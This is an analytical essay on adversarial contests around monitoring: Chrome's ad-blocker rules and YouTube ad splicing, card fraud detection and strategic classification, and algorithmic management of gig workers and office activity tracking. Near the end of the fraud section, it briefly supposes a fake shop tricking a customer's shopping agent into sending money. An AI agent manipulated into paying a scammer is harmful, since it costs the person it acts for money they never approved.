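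The most visible loss was in how pages looked. The new versions left empty boxes where ads had been in a little over 20% of the sampled screenshots, while the old versions left none.

These results are compatible with the removal of uBlock Origin, because Google banned a type of extension and developers had already rebuilt the main blockers as the permitted type. uBlock's new version, uBlock Origin Lite, did as well as the original in the experiment. Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* reported that more than 85% of actively maintained extensions had already moved to the new system when the phase-out started. Google had also raised its limit on rules after complaints from blockers' makers. The limit may matter less than it seems, because earlier research cited by Lukic and Papadopoulos found that blockers make effective use of only a small number of their rules.

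The experiment leaves out much of what people feared. Lukic and Papadopoulos started with 1,000 sites and dropped those that prevented ad blocking, along with others that blocked automated visits or didn't load properly. This was reasonable for counting ads, but the results come from sites that did not try to prevent ad blocking. Blockers would most need the flexibility they have lost against sites that change their methods every day. The study also used default settings, while some of uBlock Origin's keenest users adjust it heavily. It covered few obscure sites, which may depend on the rarely used rules that a blocker drops first, and it did not measure video ads, so it provides no evidence about YouTube.

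It also could not measure how quickly blockers will be able to respond in future. Google says it approves an update within minutes if it makes only safe changes to a blocker's list of rules. An update that adds a new blocking method presumably takes longer to approve. Google, which is itself on one side of this contest, therefore has some control over its pace.

### Ads inside the video

YouTube, which Google owns, began testing warnings to people with ad blockers in 2023 and extended them worldwide that autumn. Viewers could allow ads or pay for YouTube Premium, and for some who did neither, videos stopped playing. Three years later the contest continues, and ad-blocker developers are still releasing fixes.

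Splicing could change this contest more than the warnings have. A video ad usually reaches the browser separately from the video, so a blocker can block the ad and let the video through. With splicing, YouTube's server joins the two into a single stream, so a rule that blocks the ad would also block the video. In June 2024 the developer of SponsorBlock, an add-on that skips sponsored passages within videos, said that YouTube was testing splicing. This was a particular problem for SponsorBlock, which relies on viewers to record when each passage starts and ends, because an added ad shifts all the times that follow.

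In the four-state model, splicing is a way of disguising ads, and the legal requirement still helps the blocker. YouTube has to tell viewers when they are watching an ad, so its player needs a signal for when to show the label or a skip button. A blocker can look for the same signal, or try to recognise the ad from its pictures and sound. But *AdVersarial* also fooled a program that detects ads in radio broadcasts, using changes that listeners couldn't hear. Even a blocker that recognises every ad may not be able to skip it. If the server doesn't send the rest of the video until the ad's 30 seconds are up, the blocker can only show a blank screen in the meantime.

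The law may also be less favourable to ad blocking in audio and video. American copyright law forbids people to break effective copy protection. Storey and colleagues thought this posed little risk to blockers on ordinary pages, which rarely have such protection, but they noted that it is more common for audio and video.

Splicing doesn't require control over the browser. YouTube could do it just as well to viewers who use Firefox, and any other video service could do it too if it were willing to pay for the extra server work.

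### Paying for peace

Some of the parties have tried to reach an agreement. Under the "acceptable ads" programme, Adblock Plus and some other blockers let through ads that meet certain guidelines. Small websites can join for free, while large ones pay about 30% of the advertising income they recover. A large site that loses 100 to ad blocking and recovers 60 by joining would pay 18 and keep 42, without having to write scripts to detect ad blockers. Zhu and colleagues name Google and Microsoft among the companies that joined.

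Iqbal and colleagues report lasting concerns about the guidelines and about how openly the programme decides which ads to allow. The blocker is also supposed to act for the reader, but its maker earns money from the companies whose ads it lets through. The maker may still choose guidelines that readers would accept, since a blocker that lets in too many ads will lose users, and without users its maker has nothing to sell to advertisers. No site would pay to get past a blocker that didn't work, so anything that weakens blockers, including a change to the browser, weakens their makers' position in these negotiations.

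Subscriptions are a simpler bargain, in which viewers pay the site directly and see no ads. Detecting ad blockers makes subscriptions easier to sell, since few people will pay to remove ads they can block for free. But the site sets both the subscription price and how many ads non-subscribers see, and it can make subscribing more attractive by showing more ads. People who can't afford the subscription have little influence over the price or the number of ads, and a working blocker may be their only bargaining power.

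In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would block ads on sites that failed to meet standards set by an industry group, the Coalition for Better Ads. This may have spared many people the worst ads without their having to install anything. It also meant that Google, which sells ads, was enforcing rules on which ads other companies could show.

### What owning the browser decides

Storey and colleagues were right that the software with more privileges has the advantage, but the browser's maker decides who gets those privileges. *ShadowBlock: A Lightweight and Stealthy Adblocking Browser* describes an experimental browser that gives them to the reader. Its built-in blocker shows websites' scripts a false version of the page in which every ad seems to be in place. It defeated the detectors on all 201 tested sites that display warnings, while filter lists defeated those on 59. The sites had no chance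 to adapt, so this result may not last, but no ordinary Chrome extension could disguise the page as thoroughly.

Google's control of Chrome therefore determines which methods blockers can use there. It has had much less effect on how many ads people see, at least on popular sites that don't try to counter ad blockers, because blockers could manage without most of the powers they lost. Google may also have held back. It took nearly eight years to get from its first announcement to the final removal, and it relaxed some of the limits along the way. A company that cared mainly about security would be expected to act this way, but so would one worried about regulators or about losing users to another browser. If Google tightened the rules further while extensions were causing few security problems, the security explanation would be harder to believe.

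Readers have some protection in the meantime because they can switch browsers. Anyone who dislikes Chrome's rules can install Firefox or Brave in a few minutes and get the old uBlock Origin back. Switching isn't an option for an employee whose company allows only Chrome, or for someone watching YouTube through a television app.

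## Whether losses level off: fraud detection

A bank is in a stronger position against a thief than a website is against an ad blocker, because the bank sees each payment before the money leaves and can refuse it. Banks also have to report their losses, so payment fraud is a good place to check whether this kind of contest stabilizes.

### How a payment gets blocked

When somebody pays by card, the bank's software compares the payment with the customer's past behaviour and with known frauds, and gives it a risk score. The bank approves payments with low scores and declines those with high ones. If the score is in between, it may ask for a passcode or phone the customer.

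Suppose a bank's fraud software adds 2 points for a large amount, 1.5 for an unfamiliar shop and 1 for a new delivery address, and blocks any payment that scores above 4. A payment with all three features scores 4.5 and is blocked. The bank set those points by studying payments made before anyone was blocking fraudsters for those features. Once the software is running, a fraudster who settles for a smaller amount scores only 2.5, so the software has changed the behaviour that the points were based on.

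*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the first formal statement of this problem. People's habits drift anyway, but here they change in response to the software. In the paper's model, the adversary knows how the software scores each feature and finds the cheapest set of changes that brings the score under the limit, then makes them only if they cost less than the fraud will earn. The software's owner can predict this and adjust the scoring in advance. In tests on spam, this adjustment worked much better than an ordinary filter, though the study dealt mainly with a single move by each side.

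Li cites this paper for the claim that such games have no fixed equilibrium, but its results don't establish that. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in a simplified version, where each disguise either costs one unit or is impossible, and left the general question open. Dritsoula et al. (2017) later showed how to calculate every equilibrium of a model in which the defender weighs catching attackers against raising false alarms. Fraud can therefore settle into an equilibrium in theory, but theory can't show whether real banks and fraudsters have reached one.

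### What honest customers pay

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) lets everyone change their behaviour, whereas in Dalvi and colleagues' model only the guilty do. One player, the Jury, publishes a rule for accepting people. The other, the Contestant, can then alter their own data, and does so whenever acceptance is worth more than the alteration costs. The paper's example is a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of unread books.

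The Jury does best to expect this and set a higher threshold. If parents will pay for up to 50 extra books, a school that wants homes with 100 should require 150. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to set such rules when the cost of changing is this simple, and proved that the general problem is computationally intractable.

Banks don't publish their rules. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls full knowledge of the rule a key assumption in the field, and studies the case in which people have to estimate the rule from examples instead. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy was a lasting solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

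The family that already owned 100 books now has to buy another 50 to get what it deserved before. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem is general. Under fairly mild assumptions, any accuracy an institution gains by guarding against gaming increases the burden on the people it ought to accept.

The burden also falls unequally. Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 58 out of 100, and two reliable borrowers each have 50. If each extra point takes the first borrower one unit of effort and the second borrower two, they need 8 and 16 units to qualify. If the lender raises the bar to 66 to keep out people who game their scores, they need 16 and 32, which doubles the gap between them. In a sample of about 300,000 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have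 lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A higher bar would therefore burden reliable black borrowers more, even if each point took everyone the same effort.

In payments, the burden on third parties is false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of one million payments are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments raises 10,890 alerts, of which 900, or 8.3%, are correct. If fraudsters then adapt, and the bank can get back to catching 90% only by wrongly flagging 4% of honest payments, it raises 40,860 alerts, of which 2.2% are correct. The number of honest payments flagged has quadrupled, from 9,990 to 39,960, and the bank catches no more fraud than before.

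This may still be worthwhile for the bank. Suppose the fraudsters' adaptation has cut the catch rate to 60%, and the bank saves 150 for each fraud it stops. Returning to 90% stops another 300 frauds, which saves 45,000, but also flags another 29,970 honest payments. The bank comes out ahead if each false alarm costs it less than about 1.50. If each one also wastes customer time worth 3, customers lose about 90,000, twice what the bank saves by stopping the extra frauds.

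The example assumes the bank can only move the limit on its existing score. Milli and colleagues' proof similarly compares rules that use the same information. A bank that obtains a new kind of evidence about who is paying may be able to catch more fraud and bother fewer people. Official fraud statistics can't show whether a bank has done both or only moved its limit, because they count money lost and fraud prevented but not honest payments stopped by mistake.

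### The rate and the total

The most recent European figures are in the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (2025), which covers the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to the report, fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments from 2022 to 2024, or €2 in every €100,000. But the total value of fraud rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €3.5 billion in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024 (EBA, 2025).

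Rounding could hide a rise in the apparently steady rate. A rise from 0.0018% to 0.0021% would be an increase of about 17%, as large as the rise in the total in 2024, but both figures would round to 0.002%. The average also combines different trends. In 2024 the rate fell slightly for cards, to 0.033%, and rose for credit transfers, which are payments sent directly from one bank account to another. The EBA and ECB warn against reading much into three years of data.

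The UK has a longer record. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives ten years of card fraud as a share of spending. The report doesn't state a unit, but the figures appear to be percentages, which are converted to pence per £100 in the table. The last column shows the share of attempted fraud that banks say they stopped.

| Year | Lost per £100 spent | Total lost | Cards defrauded | Attempted fraud stopped |
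|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8.4p | £618 million | 1.8 million | 61% |
| 2019 | 8.4p | £621 million | 2.7 million | 62% |
| 2022 | 6.0p | £556 million | 2.7 million | 64% |
| 2025 | 5.7p | £595 million | 3.8 million | 69% |

The rate fell by about a third over the decade and has been nearly flat since 2022. Most of the fall came between 2019 and 2021, when the pandemic changed how people shopped, so better detection may explain only part of it. The total hardly moved. This is close to what the settling view predicts and counts against the idea that fraud losses must keep growing as each side improves.

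Card fraud has escalated in the number of cases, even though the money lost has levelled off. The number of defrauded cards has doubled while the average loss per card has fallen to £158, so criminals now have to defraud far more people to take the same amount. Banks refund almost all of these customers, but each still has to report the fraud and replace a card.

### Where the fraud went

A stable total can also hide fraud moving from one channel to another. Criminals used to copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe and make a counterfeit card. Chips are much harder to copy, and UK Finance credits them with a decline in counterfeit fraud that began in 2008. Losses from this type of fraud fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and criminals typically use the remaining counterfeit cards in countries that haven't adopted chips.

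A card's chip offers no protection when a shopper types the card number into a website. Such remote purchases accounted for 70% of British card fraud losses by 2016 and 71% in 2025. Fraud was similarly concentrated in Europe, where remote payments made up 28% of card spending in 2024 but about 83% of card fraud. By value, the fraud rate was 13 times as high for remote payments as for those made in person.

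Displacement explains only some of this. Between 2016 and 2025, counterfeit cases in the UK fell by about 90,000, while remote purchase cases rose by 1.76 million. Even if every counterfeiter had moved online and carried on at the same rate, nearly all of that rise would have had other causes, such as the growth of online shopping. Most of the money probably moved before 2016, which these figures don't cover.

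More recently, fraud has shifted from payments that a criminal makes, which the industry calls unauthorised, to payments that a criminal tricks the customer into making, which it calls authorised. In the UK, unauthorised losses fell from £784 million in 2020 to £703 million in 2025, while authorised losses rose from £421 million to £576 million. Authorised fraud grew from 35% of all losses to 45%. But authorised losses rose by £156 million while unauthorised losses fell by £80 million, so displacement from unauthorised fraud can account for at most about half of the increase.

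The change was faster across the EEA. Tricking the payer accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The total value of fraudulent transfers grew by 24%, to €2.5 billion, so losses from trickery must have risen from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while losses from other fraudulent transfers fell slightly.

This kind of fraud is hard to detect because the customer is the person paying, often from their usual phone, and so will pass an identity check. The bank has to judge whether the customer has been deceived, and an investment scam that begins with small payments may look much like ordinary saving.

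The mix of scams within this category has also changed. Scams that divert a payment meant for somebody genuine, such as a solicitor, caused more than half of authorised losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. UK Finance suggests that checks on the account holder's name help against these scams. The checks help much less when the victim means to pay the criminal, as in a fake investment or a romance scam. Losses from scams of that type rose 35% in 2025, though some of the rise comes from scams that began in earlier years, because victims can take years to realise what has happened.

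### What stronger checks and refunds changed

The EU's main response to unauthorised fraud was strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. It took effect in 2020, with exemptions for payments that are small, repeated or apparently low-risk. In 2024, card payments within the EEA made without it had twice the fraud rate, by value, of those made with it.

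Card fraud was 17 times as common for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the authentication rule may not apply, as for domestic payments. Authentication doesn't account for all of this difference, since payments between EEA countries also have more fraud than domestic ones. For credit transfers, though, authenticated payments have higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones, probably because banks demand authentication for the riskier payments.

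The exemptions from authentication show how a monitor's own rules can affect where fraud occurs. Banks may skip authentication for a remote payment that their software scores as low-risk. In 2024 these card payments had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, almost the same as the 0.091% for remote card payments in general. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments likely to qualify for an exemption. Fraudsters may instead attempt fewer of these frauds but succeed more often, because no second check stops them. Under either explanation, a low score is a much less reliable sign of safety when it also lets a payment skip authentication.

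In the UK, criminals increasingly get round passcodes by persuading customers to reveal them, but the passcodes still seem to have limited losses. The average loss per remote purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, although the number of cases more than doubled.

Refund rules, by contrast, change who pays. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, a change the consumer group Which? had campaigned for since 2016. The rules cover payments of up to £85,000 between UK accounts, if the victim claims within 13 months. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the rules. Across all authorised fraud, including payments abroad and by larger businesses, the share returned rose from 56% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. But because fraud grew, the amount victims never recovered also rose, from £212 million to £222 million.

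The inspection game predicts fewer violations when the monitor bears more of the loss, but authorised fraud in the UK rose by 19% in the first full year of the new rules. This isn't a fair test yet, because many scams come to light late. The rise might also mean that customers take less care when they expect a refund. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because fraud by trickery also grew quickly in Europe, where customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers.

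Liability may also fall on a party that sees the fraud too late. UK Finance, which represents the banks that pay now, wants technology companies to share the cost. It reports that 66% of authorised fraud cases start online, though those cases account for only 32% of losses. Still, a platform can remove a fake advert before anyone responds to it, whereas a bank may see only a customer making a payment that they insist is genuine.

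### AI on both sides

Evidence that AI has increased fraud is weaker than the warnings suggest. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection tools, write that criminals use AI to personalise scams and fake identities. BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions, but didn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. Confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose by only 7% that year. Banks may have stopped most of the extra attempts, or BioCatch may count attempts that would never have succeeded.

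Firms that handle payments made directly from bank accounts through apps and websites gave a calmer account in a June report by Open Banking (2026). They said that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally, and that manipulating people remained its main cause. In the first quarter of 2026, cases in this part of the market became more frequent but smaller, with an average loss of £676. One would expect this pattern if each attempt had become cheaper, but card fraud followed it for years before criminals had today's AI tools.

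AI could cause more trouble for detectors when honest customers use it. Modern fraud detection considers how people behave as well as what they buy, because a thief with the right password still behaves differently from the account's owner. A customer's shopping agent also behaves differently from the customer. Suppose such agents make 20,000 of the million payments in the earlier example, and the detector flags 25% of them instead of 1%. False alarms rise by nearly half, from 9,990 to about 14,800, even though agents make only 2% of the payments. If the bank sets its software to ignore unusual behaviour whenever an agent seems to be shopping, it loses a signal that would have caught some thieves.

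No official fraud statistics yet cover AI agents' payments separately. The nearest precedent is a card payment that a merchant starts under a standing permission, such as a subscription. The customer proves their identity when they give permission, but not for each later payment. In 2024 these payments had a fraud rate of 0.12% to 0.15%, compared with 0.091% for remote card payments in general. The rate for shopping agents may be lower if they can prove whom they act for, or higher because they may buy from anyone, while subscription payments go to one known company.

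Software agents will also make it harder to decide who pays for a fraud. When a fake shop tricks a customer's agent into sending money, the customer has authorised the agent but never seen the shop. Refund rules that depend on whether the customer authorised a payment were written for people who make their own purchases, and a bank could dispute such a claim for so long that the refund would not be worth the effort.

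## Whether monitored workers gain: gig platforms and workplace tracking

A ride-hailing company that wrongly suspends a driver cuts off that person's income, whereas a bank that wrongly stops a card payment usually spoils one purchase. The company's software also decides which trips to offer the driver and how much to pay for them. Researchers use the term *algorithmic management* for software that assigns work, sets pay, rates performance and dismisses people in place of a human manager. Human Rights Watch (2025) examined seven American platforms, including Uber, DoorDash and Instacart, and found that all of them manage their workers this way.

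Many drivers now use their own software to assess each trip before they accept it. The software's makers promise large increases in pay, but there is little evidence to support these promises.

### How workers respond to an algorithm

Uber and Lyft used to keep a fixed 25% of each fare. Zhang (2024), in *Demystifying Technology for Policymaking*, describes how both later began varying pay from trip to trip by a method they don't disclose. They also offer bonuses for completing a set number of trips, and a driver who falls one short typically gets no bonus. Drivers who cancel too often can drop to a lower loyalty tier, where they see less information about each trip, which can make it harder to decide which trips to take.

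Most research on how workers respond comes from interviews and observation. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed this research in *Algorithms at Work* and named workers' resistance "algoactivism". For *Hands on the Wheel* (2017), Möhlmann and Zalmanson interviewed Uber drivers in London and New York and read about 1,000 posts on a drivers' forum. Some drivers refused or cancelled bad trips, some switched between rival apps, and others worked together to game the system. Zhang, citing a 2020 study by Cameron, adds that many simply comply.

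Workers respond differently when a platform hides how it rates them. In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman used interviews, archives and observation to follow freelancers on an online labour platform for more than three years. The platform had introduced a rating with secret criteria. Some freelancers experimented to find out what raised their scores, while others did less on the platform for fear of lowering them. The secrecy made the rating harder to game, but it also kept honest workers from finding out how to improve.

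These studies are good evidence of what workers do and why, but they can't show whether workers gain from it. Zhang notes that platforms treat the necessary data as trade secrets, so researchers struggle to connect a driver's experience to the algorithm behind it.

### Fifteen seconds to judge a trip

Drivers typically have about 15 seconds to weigh the pay, distance, duration and passenger rating before an offer expires, according to The Hustle's *The third-party apps Uber and Lyft are trying to kill*. Apps such as GigU, Mystro and Maxymo, which cost roughly $5 to $19 a month, do the calculations for them. GigU reads the offer on the screen and marks it green, yellow or red, but the driver decides whether to accept it. Mystro can also accept or refuse offers by itself and take the driver offline on other apps once a trip begins.

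Platforms were cautious about banning such tools at first. Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at NYU Stern, said in remarks the school published in 2018 that the companies wanted as much of drivers' time as possible but didn't want to look like employers. Telling drivers which software they may use would have looked like something an employer does.

Lyft nevertheless blocked Mystro in March 2019. According to Gibbins, writing for The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers, Mystro's maker released a fix a week later and Lyft blocked that too. By June, Gibbins writes, the app worked only after an awkward installation that drivers had to repeat whenever their phones restarted, and some gave up on it.

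In Brazil, Uber sued the company behind GigU, then called StopClub, and lost. StopClub complained to Cade, Brazil's competition authority, that Uber was abusing its dominant position to keep drivers from using StopClub's tools. Cade opened an inquiry in January 2025, as Mercado e Consumo reported. The next month it ordered Uber to hand over data on driver bans since 2020, according to WageIndicator's *Uber Ordered to Provide Data on Operations and Driver Bans Since 2020* (2025). Cade later closed the investigation. In July 2026 a Cade councillor asked the agency's tribunal to review the case, as Baumert (2026) reported in *Brazil CADE request to review Uber, StopClub published in Official Journal*.

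In the United States, Lyft emailed drivers in 2025 to warn that they could lose their accounts for using unauthorised apps. Uber wrote to Mystro, accusing it of breaking Uber's terms of service and interfering with Uber's relationship with drivers, according to Briefly's *Rideshare drivers use apps to help them judge whether a ride is worth it*.

Between 2019 and 2025, Lyft went from blocking the software to threatening the people who used it. A website has no such power over a reader with an ad blocker. GigU reads the screen through the phone's accessibility features, so Lyft can't block it by cutting a connection to Lyft's servers, and it runs on a phone operating system that Lyft doesn't own. In *They Don't Want You to Choose Better. We Do*, GigU told drivers that platforms could not see the app and that nobody had been banned for using it. GigU has an interest in saying so, and it would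 know only about bans that drivers reported.

One of Lyft's reasons for the ban is security, because some apps ask drivers to share their login details. The Rideshare Guy's *Lyft Threatens Driver Deactivation Over Third-Party Earnings Apps* points out that Lyft offers independent developers no public way to connect safely. GigU says it never logs in to a driver's account, so this objection doesn't seem to apply to it.

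Lyft also says that such apps cancel rides automatically, slow down responses and disadvantage drivers who follow the rules. The apps could shorten or lengthen passengers' waits. If three drivers in a row let an offer expire, the passenger loses 45 seconds, whereas software could refuse all three offers almost at once. But the software is meant to refuse more often, and a passenger whose trip pays badly may be refused many more than three times. Cancelling a trip after accepting it is worse for the passenger, who has stopped looking for another car.

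Drivers have their own safety argument for using an app, because without one they have to do arithmetic while driving. Gibbins mentions offers that arrive while the car is going 45 miles an hour.

### Where the extra money would come from

Mystro and GigU both advertise gains of up to 30%. GigU's awards page, *Driving the Gig Economy's Dignity Revolution*, attributes the figure to its own users' reports. The Rideshare Guy put the gain at 10% to 15%, citing unnamed "research".

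Some of the coverage also has commercial ties to the apps. The newsletter edition *Lyft's ANTI-Driver Move* opened with a GigU advert promising gains of 25% to 30%, before discussing Lyft's threat to ban such apps. The site's founder was an adviser to Mystro in 2019, which the site disclosed. None of these figures comes with a comparison group, so the gains could instead come from experience, a busier season or better drivers choosing to buy the app.

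The fact that drivers keep paying for the apps is weak evidence of how much they gain. GigU's price in that advert was $6.95 a month, which a driver earning $1,500 a month would recover with a rise in earnings of less than 0.5%.

To get a better idea of what is plausible, suppose every trip takes 20 minutes, half pay $10 and half pay $6. The table compares the earnings, before costs, of a driver who accepts every trip with those of one who accepts only the $10 trips.

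| Time between offers while waiting | Accepts everything | Accepts only $10 trips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $21.80 an hour | $25.00 an hour | +15% |
| 5 minutes | $19.20 an hour | $20.00 an hour | +4% |
| 10 minutes | $16.00 an hour | $15.00 an hour | −6% |

A gain of 10% to 15% is believable in a busy city with widely varying offers, but the same settings could lose money in a quiet town. A good app would adjust its advice to local conditions, and avoiding bad trips would also save fuel if those were the long ones. A driver who already chose sensibly by hand would gain less than the table suggests.

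GigU says the extra profit comes out of the platforms' share. If only a few drivers use the app, most of that profit probably comes from other drivers, who get the $6 trips the app refused and have fewer $10 trips left to take. So Lyft has a point that the apps disadvantage other drivers, though Lyft decides how much the bad trips pay.

If every driver used the app, this source of gain would disappear. Suppose the busy city has only as many passengers as drivers were already carrying. If everyone refuses the $6 trips, each driver gets no more $10 trips than before, and hourly pay falls from $21.80 to about $13.60. Drivers would have good reason to start accepting the $6 trips again.

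The company can't leave half its passengers stranded for long, however. If it raises pay for the $6 trips to $8.50, accepting every trip becomes worthwhile again and all drivers earn about $25.20 an hour. But it might fund this by cutting pay for the $10 trips, and if every trip paid $8, drivers would be back at $21.80. Once all drivers use the apps, they therefore keep their gain only if they can make the company raise pay overall. The apps help with this only if enough drivers refuse low-paying trips at the same time.

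### Refusing together

Drivers have tried to do this without special software. Möhlmann and Zalmanson found Uber drivers arranging on forums to go offline together, so that the shortage would trigger higher "surge" fares. Uber replied that the practice was neither widespread nor allowed. DoorDash couriers in a Facebook group called #DeclineNow urged each other to refuse any delivery that paid less than $7, hoping the algorithm would raise its offers.

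Such campaigns are weak because each driver gains by undercutting the others. Once the others have pushed a $6 trip up to $8.50, a driver who takes it at $7 gets work the rest are still holding out for. An app could make a campaign easier to join by letting thousands of drivers set the same minimum without watching every offer, but it can't stop anyone from lowering theirs.

Algorithms can also penalise workers for acting together. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite the case as a reason workers need a say in how platforms design such systems.

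Pooling pay data carries less risk, and it can reveal things that no individual could see. In 2020, more than 200 workers for the American delivery company Shipt sent their pay records to a tool built by Dan Calacci, a researcher at MIT. The records showed that about 40% of them were earning less under a new pay formula. A single worker could easily have mistaken the cut for a few bad weeks. Zhang proposes more collective auditing of this kind, partly because policymakers want data and tend to discount anecdotes.

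Drivers have also used data protection law to demand records and explanations. In April 2023, the Amsterdam court of appeal largely sided with drivers who wanted Uber and its rival Ola to explain automated decisions about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a larger case, which began in 2020 when a French human rights group complained to France's data regulator on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch regulator took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and this August it fined the company about €825 million. Only Meta has been fined more under the same EU law, according to Stanciuc's *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (2026).

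The regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without properly informing them or giving them adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The suspected fraud included taking detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without meaning to complete them, according to a report carried by Euronext. Uber, which plans to appeal, says that those suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent dismissals.

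The fine took six years and will go to the state, so a driver who lost work in 2020 gets nothing directly from it. But it gives Uber a strong reason to change how it treats every driver in Europe, including those who never complained, whereas an app that helps one driver find better trips gives Uber no such reason.

### Looking busy at a desk

Office workers have a different problem, because monitoring software often measures activity instead of results. It may count keystrokes and mouse movements, take screenshots, or mark a person as idle after a few minutes without input. Some people game these measures with a "mouse jiggler", a device or program that keeps the pointer moving so that they appear active even when they aren't working.

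Employers have responded by dismissing workers and increasing detection. In June 2024, Bloomberg reported that the American bank Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen people in its wealth and investment business over allegations of simulated keyboard activity. Some sellers of monitoring software now advertise that it can spot suspiciously regular movement. Sellers of mouse jigglers advertise irregular movement in response, but neither feature helps employers judge whether anyone is doing a good job.

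An activity target can do more harm than cheating on it. Suppose an analyst spends five hours of an eight-hour day typing and three hours reading or talking to clients. The software records activity for 62.5% of the day, but the employer wants 85%. To comply honestly, the analyst has to move 1.8 hours from reading and clients to typing, and the work suffers. With a mouse jiggler, which simulates activity, the analyst can work as before, but the same device also hides a colleague who isn't working.

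Holmström and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding those parts draws effort away from the others. A fixed salary can then work better than rewarding what is easy to measure. In *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score* (2022), Kantor and Sundaram of the New York Times reported, for example, that software at the health company UnitedHealth marked social workers as idle while they were counselling patients away from their keyboards.

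The broader evidence gives employers little reason to escalate. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, though it did increase stress. That average covers many kinds of monitoring and jobs, so some forms may still help. The obvious alternative is to check the finished work, which takes more of a manager's time but can't be faked with a jiggler.

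### What platforms must now explain

Legislators have concentrated on dismissals, where a false alarm does the most damage. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third of them, about 40 people, said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the companies later cleared nearly half of that group, fewer than 20 people. These numbers are small, and workers who never got their accounts back may have been harder to find, so the survey can't give a reliable error rate. It does suggest that mistakes are common enough to justify letting workers appeal.

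New York City's Local Law 52 of 2026 would stop large ride-hailing companies from quickly dismissing drivers without just cause or a genuine economic reason. It requires 14 days' notice and may require companies to reinstate some drivers removed as far back as 2019. Uber and Lyft sued in June, arguing that the law would keep dangerous drivers on the road and make passengers reveal details of misconduct to the drivers they had accused (Stempel, 2026, *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law*). The risk to passengers is serious. At the start of June, Uber faced 3,571 lawsuits in one federal court over alleged sexual misconduct by drivers.

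The law was due to take effect on 28 July, but a federal judge blocked it. Unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. As of November, the law was still not in force.

A companion law for delivery workers, Local Law 34, is due to take effect in January. It would require companies to give notice and a reason for deactivating a worker, to do so only as a last resort and to provide an independent appeal. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October to stop it (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*). Instacart said it had deactivated about 5% of its workers, around 600 people, in the past year. Amazon's rate of 2.9% comes to about 2,100 workers. Amazon calls deactivations rare, but neither company's figures show how many were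 mistakes.

Uber's main objection to giving reasons is that couriers could use them to evade its fraud detection. This common argument for secrecy justifies withholding a detector's settings better than it justifies withholding the reasons for a decision. A driver who learns that Uber objected to the route on three particular trips can point to a closed road, but still doesn't know how long a detour has to be before the software flags it. Instacart's objection, that even a little detail may reveal which customer complained, is harder to answer. An independent reviewer could see the complaint in confidence, but the worker would then have to answer an accusation without knowing all of it.

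The EU has gone further, at least in law. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them. Only a human may suspend or dismiss someone, and platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. They must also give workers a private channel to communicate and organise, which would make it easier to coordinate refusals and pool pay data.

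Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, though several other countries have adopted parts of them. Eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Unions fear that some countries will weaken their existing labour laws when they adopt the rules, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. A directive binds governments, so most of the 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU generally can't rely on it against a company yet. They can still use data protection law, as the French drivers did.

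Platforms can respond to such laws. New York's minimum pay rule makes ride-hailing companies pay drivers for time between trips. According to the New York City Comptroller, Uber and Lyft began locking drivers out of their apps in 2024, which reduced the waiting time the companies had to pay for. Drivers who are locked out receive no trip offers, so software that picks the best offer can't help them.

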